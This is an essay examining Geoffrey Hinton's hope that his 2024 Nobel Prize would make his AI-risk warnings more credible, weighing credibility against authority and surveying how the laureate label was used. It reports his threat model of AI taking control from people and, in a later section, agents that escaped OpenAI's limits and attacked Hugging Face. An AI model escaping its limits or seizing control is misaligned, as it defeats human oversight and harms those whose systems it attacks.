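# Geoffrey Hinton's hope that his Nobel Prize would make his warnings about AI more credible

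## What Hinton said about the prize and his credibility

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's artificial intelligence. On 8 October 2024 he won the Nobel Prize in Physics jointly with the American physicist John Hopfield. He had spent about a year and a half warning publicly that AI could escape human control. Within hours of the news, he told interviewers that the prize might help people believe him.

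Hinton's best-known remark on the subject, that the prize might make him "more credible", was about getting people to accept that AI chatbots understand language. He expressed the same hope for his warnings about AI's dangers in two other interviews, one later that day and one in December 2024.

In all of these remarks, Hinton was talking about his credibility, meaning how willing an audience is to believe a speaker, whether or not it has good reason to. This differs from authority, which a speaker has when he knows the subject well enough for his word to be a good reason to believe a claim. Hinton was predicting how his audience would respond, and he did not argue that a Nobel Prize made his warnings more likely to be true.

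### Hinton's career and his warnings

Hinton began graduate study in AI at Edinburgh in 1972 and has worked on neural networks ever since, for much of that time against the advice of nearly everyone around him. A neural network consists of many simple connected units and learns from examples by strengthening some connections and weakening others. Nobody writes out the rules it follows. The approach had its breakthrough in 2012, when two of his students at the University of Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built the image-recognition network AlexNet with his help. From 2013 he also worked half time for Google.

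Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023. He said on Twitter that he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google" (Reuters, *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'*, 2023). In an oral-history interview for the University of Edinburgh in June 2024, he said that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. The two accounts are compatible, and his warnings came well before the prize.

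Hinton described two kinds of danger from AI in an interview in Stockholm on 6 December 2024, published by the Nobel Prize as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. In the short term, he said, people will misuse AI to fake videos that corrupt elections, craft better cyber-attacks and perhaps design new viruses. He also counted lost jobs and a wider gap between rich and poor among the short-term dangers. In the longer term, AI systems may become more intelligent than people and take control from them, which he calls the existential threat. He put the chance of AI smarter than people within about twenty years at roughly 50%, and said that nobody knows what happens after that.

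The prize was for much older work. *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' press release of 8 October, gives the official citation as "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". It does not mention safety. Hopfield had invented a network that stores images and can restore a damaged one by changing its units step by step, always lowering a quantity that works like energy in physics, until it reaches the stored image most like the damaged one. In the 1980s Hinton built on this to make the Boltzmann machine, which uses statistical physics, the study of systems with very many similar parts. It learns from examples by adjusting its connections until it is likely to produce similar examples when it runs. Today's models instead learn by backpropagation, which adjusts a network's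 connections according to its errors. Hinton helped introduce that method too.

### The call from the Nobel website

Adam Smith, who telephones new laureates for the Nobel Prize website, reached Hinton at two or three in the morning. Hinton was staying at an inexpensive Californian hotel, where he couldn't get online and the phone line was bad. The full transcript is in the Nobel Prize's *First reactions. Telephone interview, October 2024* (2024).

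Smith first asked what would allay the fears about AI that Hinton had expressed in public. Hinton had no solution to offer. He said everybody knows the remedy for climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, and the trouble is political will. With AI, he said, people have much less idea of what will happen or what to do about it. He singled out "the existential threat of these things getting out of control and taking over" and said that governments could force the big companies to spend a lot more on safety research. Smith asked about the Asilomar conferences, at which biologists had agreed on limits to their own genetic experiments. Hinton thought they were a good model but expected AI to be a lot harder because it has many more practical uses.

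Smith then brought up large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which train on text to predict and produce language. He supposed that Hinton's fear came partly from a belief that these models are "much closer to understanding than a lot of people say", and asked whether Hinton thought the Nobel Prize would make a difference "in this area".

Hinton took Smith's question to be about whether AI models understand language, though it could also have been about his fears of AI. He thought the prize would make a difference, and he hoped it would make him "more credible when I say these things really do understand what they're saying". When Smith asked whether he worried that people didn't take him seriously, Hinton complained about linguists, which suggests he was still thinking about understanding rather than the existential threat. He said that a whole school of linguistics "that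 comes from Chomsky" thinks it complete nonsense to say these models understand anything. He thought the school was wrong, and that neural networks were now much better at processing language than anything it had produced.

Since before he went into AI, Hinton had thought Noam Chomsky's theory that the core of grammar is innate was rubbish. He told the University of Edinburgh that he had worked as a research assistant on a project to test the theory on children between three and five. The researchers recorded the children at home with small radio microphones, collected a sixth of a million utterances, and then did not know how to analyse them. For his doctorate, he planned a system called LUDWIG, short for Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar. Given this fifty-year disagreement, we need not assume he meant anything besides language when he said he would like people to believe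 him about language.

### How it came to be read as a remark about danger

According to the summary the website's editors placed above the transcript, Hinton hopes that the prize may lead people to take "the fears he voices more seriously". The same phrase accompanied the podcast version of the call, Nobel Prize Conversations' *First Reactions* (2024).

Hinton said nothing of the kind to Smith. In the transcript, only Smith uses the words "fears" and "seriously." The editors' mistake is understandable, because Smith's question combined the fear and the understanding, and the two men had just been discussing the existential threat. But a reader who knows the call only from the summary will think "more credible" was about the danger of AI.

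That slip matters because the two claims are different. The claim that a language model understands what it says is about systems that exist now, while the claim that AI may take control from people is a forecast. The forecast needs at least two more steps: AI has to become more intelligent than people, and people then have to fail to keep control of it. A linguist whom Hinton convinced that language models understand what they say could still think either step unlikely. Hinton himself leaves the second step open. In his Nobel Prize interview in Stockholm, he called it crazy to say that everything will be fine and equally crazy to say that AI will inevitably take over. Most misuse, such as sending fraudulent emails, does harm whether or not the model understands what it writes.

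Yet Hinton's fear of a takeover rests partly on his view that the models understand. He told the University of Edinburgh that he had concentrated on the existential threat because many people dismissed it as science fiction, believing that the models "were just stochastic parrots and didn't understand anything". (A stochastic parrot is a system that strings words together by probability, without grasping what they mean.) He thought this "deeply wrong". He gave much the same reason in Global News' *AI could ‘take control’ and ‘make us irrelevant’ as it advances* (October 2024), saying that the long-term dangers concerned him most because people think they are "maybe just science fiction".

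Hinton's reasoning seems to be that if a chatbot only imitates understanding, a better chatbot may be only a better imitation, and talk of machines that outwit their makers sounds fanciful. If it does understand, the technology already has some real intelligence and could gain more. He also says he knows of hardly any case in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. His one good example is a baby controlling its mother, but he says the difference in intelligence there is small and it took a lot of evolution to make that control possible. If people came to believe him about understanding, they would lose one reason to dismiss his warning, but they would still need separate reasons to think it correct.

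### The remarks about danger

In *The Godfather of AI* (2024), New York Times reporter Cade Metz interviewed Hinton on the day of the award. Metz's first question is about "this morning's news", and the University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world* describes Hinton switching back and forth mid-interview between the Times and the BBC that day. Most of the conversation is about the science, though Hinton remarked in passing that a Nobel Prize for computer science would have been more appropriate if there were one. Metz then pointed out that Hinton had won a Nobel for helping to create a technology that he now feared would cause serious danger for humanity, and asked for his feelings on the matter.

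"Having the Nobel Prize could mean that people will take me more seriously," Hinton said.

Hinton was answering a question about danger, and nobody had mentioned machine understanding, so he probably meant his warnings, though the interviewer had again been the one to bring up danger. Metz tried to clarify this by asking whether he meant being taken more seriously "when you warn of future dangers". The version of the interview published in India on 28 October 2024 ends with that question and includes no reply.

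Hinton also warned about AI at two press conferences that day, but the line about credibility comes from neither. At the Academy's, held by remote link, he compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and spoke of "the threat of these things getting out of control", according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024). The university's *In his words* reports that at its own press conference he said that no one really knows whether people will be able to control things more intelligent than themselves, and that many of the best young researchers should work on safety. BetaKit asked the question closest to Metz's, which was how he reconciled the award with his outspokenness about the dangers of AI. According to its *‘AI godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, he replied that the Nobel committee had also recognised his advocacy for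 AI safety, though the citation does not mention it.

None of these reports mentions Hinton's hope that the prize would make his warnings more credible. Neither does *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (CKPG Today, 2024), a Canadian Press account of a third press conference, in Stockholm on 7 December, where he talked about autonomous weapons and wishing he had thought of safety earlier. He may have said something similar to reporters that their reports left out, but the documented source for "more credible" is the telephone call with Smith.

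The plainest statement about danger came two months after the award. Chris Sorensen profiled Hinton in the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows...* (2024), which appeared on 5 December, five days before the ceremony. Strangers now recognised Hinton in the street and asked for selfies, and on a flight to Toronto an attendant had taken the intercom to announce that he was on board. He planned to put this to use. "It will be useful when I talk about AI risks," he told Sorensen, and then: "It will make people take me more seriously." The "it" in the article is his growing fame, which the prize had raised to a new level without having created it. This time Hinton named the risks himself, with no interviewer's question in print to lead him there. Sorensen's example of the fame at work is an invitation to join a webinar with winners of the Nobel Peace Prize on whether AI should have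 a say in launching nuclear weapons. (Hinton thought it a bad idea.)

His wording grew firmer over those two months, from "hopefully" in the early hours of 8 October to "could" when he spoke to Metz later that day and "will" by December. Three short answers to different people are weak evidence that he grew more confident, and he had already told Smith that he thought the prize would make a difference. If his confidence did grow, two months of attention would explain it. What he expected from the prize also changed. With Smith, he hoped that people would believe a particular claim about language models. With Metz and Sorensen, he expected people to take him more seriously, which is a weaker expectation because a person can take a warning seriously and still decide that it is wrong.

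## Whether a physics prize is a reason to believe warnings about AI

People should take Hinton more seriously because of the prize only if it adds to his authority, and a prize can raise a speaker's credibility without doing so.

In conversation the two run together easily. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, mentioned Hinton's Nobel Prize, granted that people call him a doomer, and asked "why wouldn't you listen to a man who's devoted his life" to the science of AI. It's a fair question. For the prize itself to be a reason to listen, though, a whole argument has to hold:

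1. The prize certifies that Hinton made a founding contribution to neural networks.
2. Someone who made such a contribution understands these systems unusually well.
3. Someone who understands them that well is a good judge of the dangers they will pose.
4. So his warnings deserve more belief than they would without the prize.

The argument gets weaker as it goes on.

### What the prize certifies

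One could object that a physics prize has no bearing on AI, and many physicists disliked the award. Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* (2024) quotes Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, who found it hard to see a physics discovery in the work and guessed that the Nobel "got hit by AI hype". Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist in Munich, said the research falls into computer science. Others welcomed the choice. Matt Strassler, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, thought the work belonged to physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience, and Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 physics prize, wanted the award to expand into areas that were not part of physics in the past.

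Hinton has some sympathy with the complaint. In his Stockholm interview with the Nobel Prize, he recalled that his first thought when the call came was "I don't do physics", and that he suspected a prank. For a couple of days he thought it far more likely that he was dreaming, because he put the odds of someone who is "really a psychologist" winning the physics prize at one in two million.

But the physicists were arguing about which discipline should get the credit. The objection that Hinton's prize was only in physics is weak, because if the work is really computer science, the prize honours knowledge of AI, which is the subject of his warnings.

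Who awards the prize matters more. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who congratulated Hinton warmly in *Nobel Prizes for AI!* (2024), observed that physicists and chemists sit on the Nobel committees, while computer scientists, many of them with deep knowledge of AI, choose the winners of the Turing Award. Hinton had shared a Turing Award in 2019, five years before his Nobel, and that award was better evidence of his standing among experts in AI.

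Whether Hinton invented backpropagation matters less, because the prize citation never names the method and a person can understand a method thoroughly without having invented it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of Hinton's approach, took the citation to mean that Hinton won for inventing backpropagation, and objected in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* (2024) that he didn't invent it. Marcus quoted the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg, who credits Paul Werbos's 1974 Harvard thesis, and pointed to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who traces the method back further. They may well be right about the history.

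A more awkward fact is that today's AI has moved away from the work the prize honoured. Hinton told Metz that backpropagation has less to do with physics than Boltzmann machines do. He compared the Boltzmann machine to an enzyme, which gets a reaction over a barrier without being part of the final product. Researchers once used Boltzmann machines to prepare deep networks for training with backpropagation, but later found they could do without them. The philosopher Peter Ludlow argues more harshly in *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…* (2025) that Boltzmann machines play no real role in large language models and that the Nobel organisation misled the public by suggesting otherwise. He doesn't blame Hinton, who he thinks might agree with much of this.

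Hinton plainly knows the modern systems, since he helped introduce backpropagation and worked on neural networks for half a century. That work is better evidence of his knowledge than the prize is. If he had done nothing except the Boltzmann machine, the argument would have a serious problem.

Hinton told BetaKit on the day of the award that he thought the prize certified something about safety, but the citation does not mention safety. Speeches at the December ceremony did, though only as general cautions. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits"* (2024) quotes Ellen Moons, who chaired the physics committee, saying that everyone shares a responsibility to see that people use the technology safely and ethically. Astrid Söderbergh Widding, who chaired the Nobel Foundation's board, said that only international collaboration could manage the "unimaginable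 consequences" that genetic technologies and AI might bring. In the passages BetaKit quotes, neither woman credited Hinton's advocacy or spoke of AI taking control. Hinton raised that risk himself at the banquet, where he said that digital beings more intelligent than people "are no longer science fiction."

### Whether Hinton understands these systems

Some critics deny that he does, at least on the point that matters most to him. The technology writer Paris Marx argued in a newspaper column after the award that Hinton had succumbed to the ELIZA effect, the habit of reading human qualities into a computer program. ELIZA was a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the mid-1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It understood nothing, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. According to Marx, Hinton reasons that because artificial networks resemble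 brains, they must work like brains and therefore have some understanding, which will grow until it exceeds ours. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, has likewise accused people like Hinton of mistaking the ability to churn out text for a sign that there is meaning behind it.

Hinton thinks some scientists are ignoring evidence that chatbots understand when they call the chatbots' performance "just a statistical trick." He made this complaint in an interview in Stockholm but didn't go through the evidence, so a listener who sided with him because of the interview would have been relying on his authority.

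Part of the criticism looks weaker than it did in 2024, when Marx wrote that the existential threat was still science fiction. Two years later, Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, mentioned in passing that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Hinton recalled that the idea of rogue agents communicating among themselves had seemed fanciful to people a few years earlier. "And it's all happened," he said. The ELIZA effect can't explain a break-in, because it describes how fluent conversation fools people, and breaking into a computer network doesn't depend on that.

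The break-in does little to settle Bender's point about meaning, which depends on what one counts as understanding. But it makes the point less important to the argument about danger, because a break-in, like a fraudulent email, does damage whether or not the AI behind it understands anything. The break-in also doesn't show that AI will take control from people, which would require far more than getting past one company's limits.

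Some people with credentials as good as Hinton's disagree with him, so a listener can't decide whom to believe by credentials alone. Hinton shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, who has the same fear, and Yann LeCun, who has ridiculed it for years. Demis Hassabis, who won a share of the 2024 chemistry Nobel, signed a statement in 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and kept building the technology at Google DeepMind. Daron Acemoglu, a winner of the 2024 economics prize, argued that year that talk of superintelligence distracts from what people and companies do with AI now.

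Hinton accepts part of this. He said in Stockholm that scientists understand the technology much better than politicians or the public do, but that "the scientists still disagree". That seems right. Expertise is a reason to prefer Hinton's opinion, or LeCun's, to a senator's, but it doesn't help a listener choose between Hinton and LeCun.

In the same interview, Hinton told a story that fits poorly with any appeal to prizes. When he was about nine, he heard his father on a radio programme about continental drift. Alfred Wegener, a climatologist, had proposed around 1920 that the continents move, citing matching soils and fossils on coasts an ocean apart, glacial scrapes in the tropics and coal in the Arctic. Nearly all geologists thought the idea was rubbish and kept it out of the textbooks. Hinton offered this as a parallel to the long rejection of neural networks, and it is a good one.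 But the geologists had the authority, so anyone who went by credentials rather than Wegener's evidence got the wrong answer. Hinton also warned young researchers that most ideas that seem right to them and wrong to everybody else really are wrong.

### From understanding AI to judging its dangers

Marx's second argument doesn't depend on whether chatbots understand anything. Marx wrote that Hinton deserves recognition for advancing AI, but that this doesn't mean we need to turn to him about its broader consequences for society. The Hindu's *AI's Cassandra moment* (2024) similarly questioned whether Hinton's assessment of the dangers should carry more weight than Elon Musk's.

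How much this weakens his warnings depends on the danger. Job losses and the effect of fake videos on elections depend on economics and politics, in which the inventor of a learning method has no special authority. Whether people can control something more intelligent than themselves is partly a technical question. Hinton worries partly because many identical copies of a digital network can learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by exchanging the strengths of their connections, which brains can't do. He is about as qualified as anyone alive to make this claim about neural networks, but much less qualified to say what companies and governments would do about it.

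His remarks on discrimination have the same split. Marx complained that Hinton brushes aside harms that AI already does, and cited his comment to CNN in 2023 that such concerns "weren't as existentially serious". In Stockholm Hinton gave a technical reason for worrying less about bias than other people do. One can freeze a model's connections and measure how much it discriminates, whereas people who notice that someone is measuring them behave differently. That is a real insight into measurement. It leaves out whether a prison service that buys a parole model will bother to measure anything. (It is unfair to say that he ignores present harms altogether. At the banquet he listed echo chambers, mass surveillance and phishing before he came to the existential threat.)

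Hinton is a poor example of what scientists sometimes jokingly call "Nobel disease", the tendency of a few laureates to champion strange ideas outside their own fields. The usual example is Linus Pauling's enthusiasm for vitamin C. Hinton was giving his warnings well before the prize, and they concern the technology he worked on. His critics have a better example in something he said in 2016.

### The forecast about radiologists

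At a machine-learning conference in Toronto that year, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff but hasn't yet looked down. Marcus makes these remarks the centrepiece of his imaginary museum in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* (2025).

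Hinton's prediction about radiologists was terrible career advice. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the following decade, and there is a large shortage, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55% after 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (2025). A radiology resident writing in The New Republic in October 2024 knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

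(One recent version of the criticism overreaches. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, set the forecast beside a shortfall of about 600 imaging workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Those are technologists, who operate the scanners, and Hinton's forecast wasn't about them.)

The forecast was more accurate about machines, though their progress came later than predicted. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that radiologists still beat five leading general-purpose models on 50 difficult cases. A year later, *Science* published a paper on DAMO RADAR, a specialised model from Alibaba and a hospital in Hangzhou that looks for 146 conditions in 18 organs on contrast-enhanced CT scans of the abdomen. *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), describes a test in which the model and 26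 radiologists from 14 institutions each read the scans of 300 patients. On average, the model did better than 23 of the radiologists, including all 15 junior doctors. The other three, all senior, did slightly better than the model.

In the tenth year of Hinton's forecast of "five, maybe ten" years, AI outperformed most of the radiologists tested on one hard kind of scan, but the test gave neither side the patient history or laboratory results that doctors normally use. Xiao Wenbo, the head of radiology at the Hangzhou hospital, said colleagues kept asking how soon they could have the model, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese article whose title begins "Hinton was wrong!" With the model's help, doctors caught about 10% more of the disease and read each scan about 30% faster.

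Hinton conceded much of this in May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* (2025), he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong on timing but not direction. That defence works for what he said about deep learning, but not for "stop training radiologists", which only follows if reading images is the whole job. Radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures, and the US public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The economist Joshua Gans heard Hinton's argument in person in 2016 and found it compelling. When he and his co-authors later worked through it for a book, they identified five roles in medical imaging that people would keep, at least for a while.

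Marx's argument would lead one to expect this kind of mistake. Hinton was roughly right about the machine but badly wrong about the institution around it. His warnings about a takeover depend on both kinds of judgment, so the episode is a reason to trust him less on how people will respond to AI than on what AI will be able to do.

Hinton's errors about timing are not much evidence that he exaggerates, because they have gone in both directions. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he said deep learning would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, which now looks too long for abdominal CT. He also says that he used to think superintelligence was a long way off and wishes he had worried about it sooner.

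### Huang's attack and Hinton's reply

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton on Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026 that "all of his predictions have been wrong". Klein had asked about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe from AI. Huang replied that the figure had no grounding in science or research and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

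Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, and his "all" is plainly false of Hinton, who bet his career on neural networks when nearly everyone in computer science thought they were hopeless. But Huang's remark about scientists is correct, and Hinton had more or less said so already. He told CNN in August that estimates like his are a "wild guess" because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a precise probability, so whatever authority he has doesn't extend to his estimate.

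His answer to Huang, which Constantin takes from a Guardian interview in October, was that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If someone told you a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, you wouldn't get on it.

The bus example is right that you don't need to know the bus will crash, or even whether the chance is 10% or 5%, to stay off it. A safe arrival therefore wouldn't prove the warning wrong. But the example works only if the person who quotes the odds knows something about the bus, which is what Huang disputes. You also lose little by refusing the bus, since another will be along shortly. Giving up or slowing AI would mean losing a good deal more, so the size of the risk matters more than the example suggests.

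A speaker who says he isn't predicting also makes his warnings harder to judge, because if nothing that happens can count against them, listeners can't build up a record of how good they are. Hinton has since said something a little easier to check. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reports his warning in November that AI might cause a major incident by the end of 2027, for instance by knocking out the power supply or the banks for a while. He presents this only as a possibility, so the absence of an incident wouldn't refute it, but a blackout caused by AI would be some evidence in its favour.

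### What a listener learns from the prize

Suppose, though, that Hinton's opinion is worth something as evidence. It still doesn't follow that the prize makes it worth more.

Suppose a listener who has never heard of Hinton puts the chance that the existential threat is real at 10%. She reads about the prize and learns that a founder of the field is worried. She thinks a founder would be twice as likely to worry if the threat were real as if it were not, so her odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. Her neighbour also starts at 10%, but he has known about Hinton and his fears since 2023, and his estimate already takes them into account. He learns from the prize only what a committee in Stockholm thinks of some research from the 1980s, so he stays at 10%.

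The first listener raised her estimate because of Hinton's opinion, which she heard about through the prize but could just as well have read in a newspaper profile. She should also keep reading. If she learns that LeCun is not worried, and counts that as equally strong evidence in the other direction, her odds halve and her estimate returns to 10%.

People who think a lot about AI risk reached a similar view within days of the award. *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* (2024), a discussion of existential risk ("x-risk") on the forum LessWrong, began with someone who had changed their mind very little because of either Hinton or LeCun and wondered why others made so much of Hinton. Several commenters replied that his concern mattered mainly for outreach to the public and to elites. One suggested that Hinton might have seen unreleased systems at Google. That would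 be a good reason to give his opinion extra weight, but it would come from his old job, not his prize, and by 2026 anything he saw there was more than three years old.

The most useful reply argued that Hinton's concern is better evidence that worrying about AI "isn't silly" than that the worry is correct. Many people don't argue against the existential threat so much as laugh at it, as a fantasy of nerds or a sales pitch by technology companies. It's hard to keep laughing at a worry that Geoffrey Hinton shares, and a Nobel Prize is rather effective at countering that kind of dismissal. Another commenter called him "the ultimate appeal-to-authority" and admitted that this was not a very rational argument, but added that dismissing an idea because of its low status was even less rational.

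## How the laureate label was used and what effect it had

Hinton expected the prize to change how people responded to him, so any effect should show in his audience. People can notice a warning without believing it, or believe it without acting on it, as many smokers do with health warnings. Attention, belief and action therefore need separate evidence, and the evidence for attention is by far the strongest.

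### What Hinton did with the prize

On the day of the award, Hinton used his new platform to attack the head of an AI company. He had slept for two hours and had spoken for barely more than a minute at a press briefing when he said he was "particularly proud" that one of his students had fired Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. When reporters asked him to explain, he said Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits". Hetzner (2024), in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud*, identifies the student as Ilya Sutskever, who had joined three other board members in removing Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever quickly regretted removing him.

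Fortune put Hinton's remark about Altman's priorities in a headline the next morning, introducing it with the words "New Nobel Prize winner", although the physics of neural networks has no bearing on those priorities.

Hinton prepared his banquet speech of 10 December 2024 more carefully. It is about 250 words long in the transcript BetaKit published, and roughly a third of it is about the existential threat. He began by saying that higher productivity would be a wonderful advance if everyone shared in it equally. Then he turned to the short-term risks, including new viruses and weapons that choose their own victims, and asked governments and international organisations to give them "urgent and forceful attention". He asked only for research on the existential threat, to find out how to prevent AI from wanting to take control, though he added that companies chasing short-term profits would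 not put safety first. Ten months later he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists agree that it is safe.

That December, the University of Toronto reported that Hinton had been invited to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with winners of the Peace Prize. This is probably the opportunity that owed most to his own prize, because his other audiences had been listening to him since 2023.

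Other laureates had warned about their own work before Hinton, and CNN's Meg Tirrell collected some examples in *With AI warning, Nobel winner joins ranks of laureates* (2024), published the week of the award. Frédéric Joliot shared the 1935 chemistry prize for making the first artificial radioactive atoms. In his Nobel lecture he predicted explosive chain reactions and hoped that future investigators would take "the necessary precautions". Ten years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs. Alexander Fleming, who shared the 1945 medicine prize for penicillin, warned in his lecture that people who took too little of the drug would make microbes resistant to it. Resistant infections killed 1.27 million people in 2019, by the World Health Organization's count, although an infectious-disease doctor told Tirrell that giving people antibiotics they don't need has probably contributed more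 to resistance than low doses. Both men's warnings were broadly right, but even with the prominence of a Nobel Prize, neither man prevented what he feared.

Paul Berg's case went better. He helped develop recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, and he and his colleagues met at Asilomar in 1975 to work out safeguards. This is the conference that Adam Smith offered Hinton as a model. Berg later thought it crucial that the concerns had come from the scientists themselves, which won them public admiration and room to deal with the problem. But he didn't win his Nobel until 1980, so the most successful warning in Tirrell's collection came before the prize. (By 2001 Berg also thought that the dangers he and his colleagues had feared did not exist.)

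At a conference in New York in May 2026, someone asked Hinton how he compared with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb and came to regret it. "Oppenheimer never got the Nobel Prize in physics," Hinton joked, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. That is true, but Oppenheimer is still the person people think of when a scientist worries about what he has made.

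### Headlines

Journalists began using the laureate label at once, alongside the older nickname "godfather of AI". The headlines below are only examples, so they don't show how common each description was.

In the week of the award, Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity* put Hinton's nickname first and reported the prize as news. Two days after the announcement, the headline of Confino (2024), *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, began with the laureate label. The headline of RBC-Ukraine's *Nobel Prize winner warns world about artificial intelligence dangers* (2024) gave neither Hinton's name nor his field. CGTN's *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024) similarly used the prize in place of a name for his co-winner John Hopfield, who called recent advances in AI "very unnerving".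 Readers of either headline had little besides the prize to help them decide whether to read about the warning.

The nickname "Godfather of AI" was still in use in 2026. It appears in the headlines of Lichtenberg's article and Rogelberg's (2026) *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, which also uses "Nobel laureate" in the photo caption and the text. CNN's Matt Egan followed the same pattern that summer in *Godfather of AI*. In September, CTV's John Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* on a letter signed by "Canada's so-called 'Godfather of AI'". In October, Constantin used both the nickname and the laureate label.

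The nickname "Godfather of AI" may have lasted because it shows that Hinton knows about AI, while a "Nobel laureate" could have won for medicine or literature.

Some writers leave out that the prize was for physics. Egan called Hinton a "Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist", and TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* (2026) used almost the same words in November, which could lead a reader to think there is a Nobel Prize for computer science. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* (2025) said he had won "for his pioneering work in AI systems". This is mostly harmless, because the committee did honour work on neural networks. None of these writers presented Hinton's warnings as the Nobel committee's own view, which would be much worse. BetaKit's article on the ceremony came closest, repeating without comment his claim that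 the committee had recognised his advocacy for AI safety.

### Open letters and politicians

Campaigners have a stronger reason than journalists to use the label, since they want signatures to impress people. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. Its organisers list Hinton as "Nobel Laureate in Physics" and "Turing Award Winner", above his university post.

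The organisers also advertise "15 Nobel Prize and Turing Award recipients" near the top of their page. The names shown add up to 15 only if you count three people whose Nobel went to an organisation. One received the Peace Prize on behalf of the international chemical-weapons watchdog, and two served on the UN's climate panel. The organisers disclose this beside each name, but their decision to count these people suggests how much they value the label.

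It worked on at least one headline writer. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* put the laureates first, and its opening sentence counted ten of them before it reached two former heads of state. But a head count treats all laureates alike. Of the nine people on the page who won a Nobel in their own right, only Hinton and Hopfield won for work on neural networks. The others include three economists and the gene-editing pioneer Jennifer Doudna. Their names add credibility, but hardly any authority about AI. (On whether governments could negotiate such an agreement, the best authority among the nine may be Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia with a Peace Prize.)

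The call to prohibit superintelligence came a month later. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that organised it, promoted its "Eight Nobel Laureates" but in the same sentence listed Hinton among the "scientists and AI experts". An early summary in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter listed five laureates, then the two most cited scientists of all time. News agencies described Hinton differently on the day the call came out. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) gave his nickname and mentioned his Nobel Prize in Physics. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called him an "artificial intelligence pioneer" and listed him second, after Prince Harry.

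Coverage of the letter of 13 October 2026 varied in the same way. In the letter, more than 400 scientists asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack and to record containment failures. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) called Hinton a "Nobel Prize winner". The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) and Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) called him and Bengio "AI pioneers" without mentioning the Nobel. Reuters mentioned his Turing Award, which is better evidence than the Nobel that he knows the subject.

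The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which scientists wrote for governments, lists Hinton among its senior advisers as "Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto", without mentioning his Nobel Prize. Daron Acemoglu, the economics laureate, is also listed with only his university.

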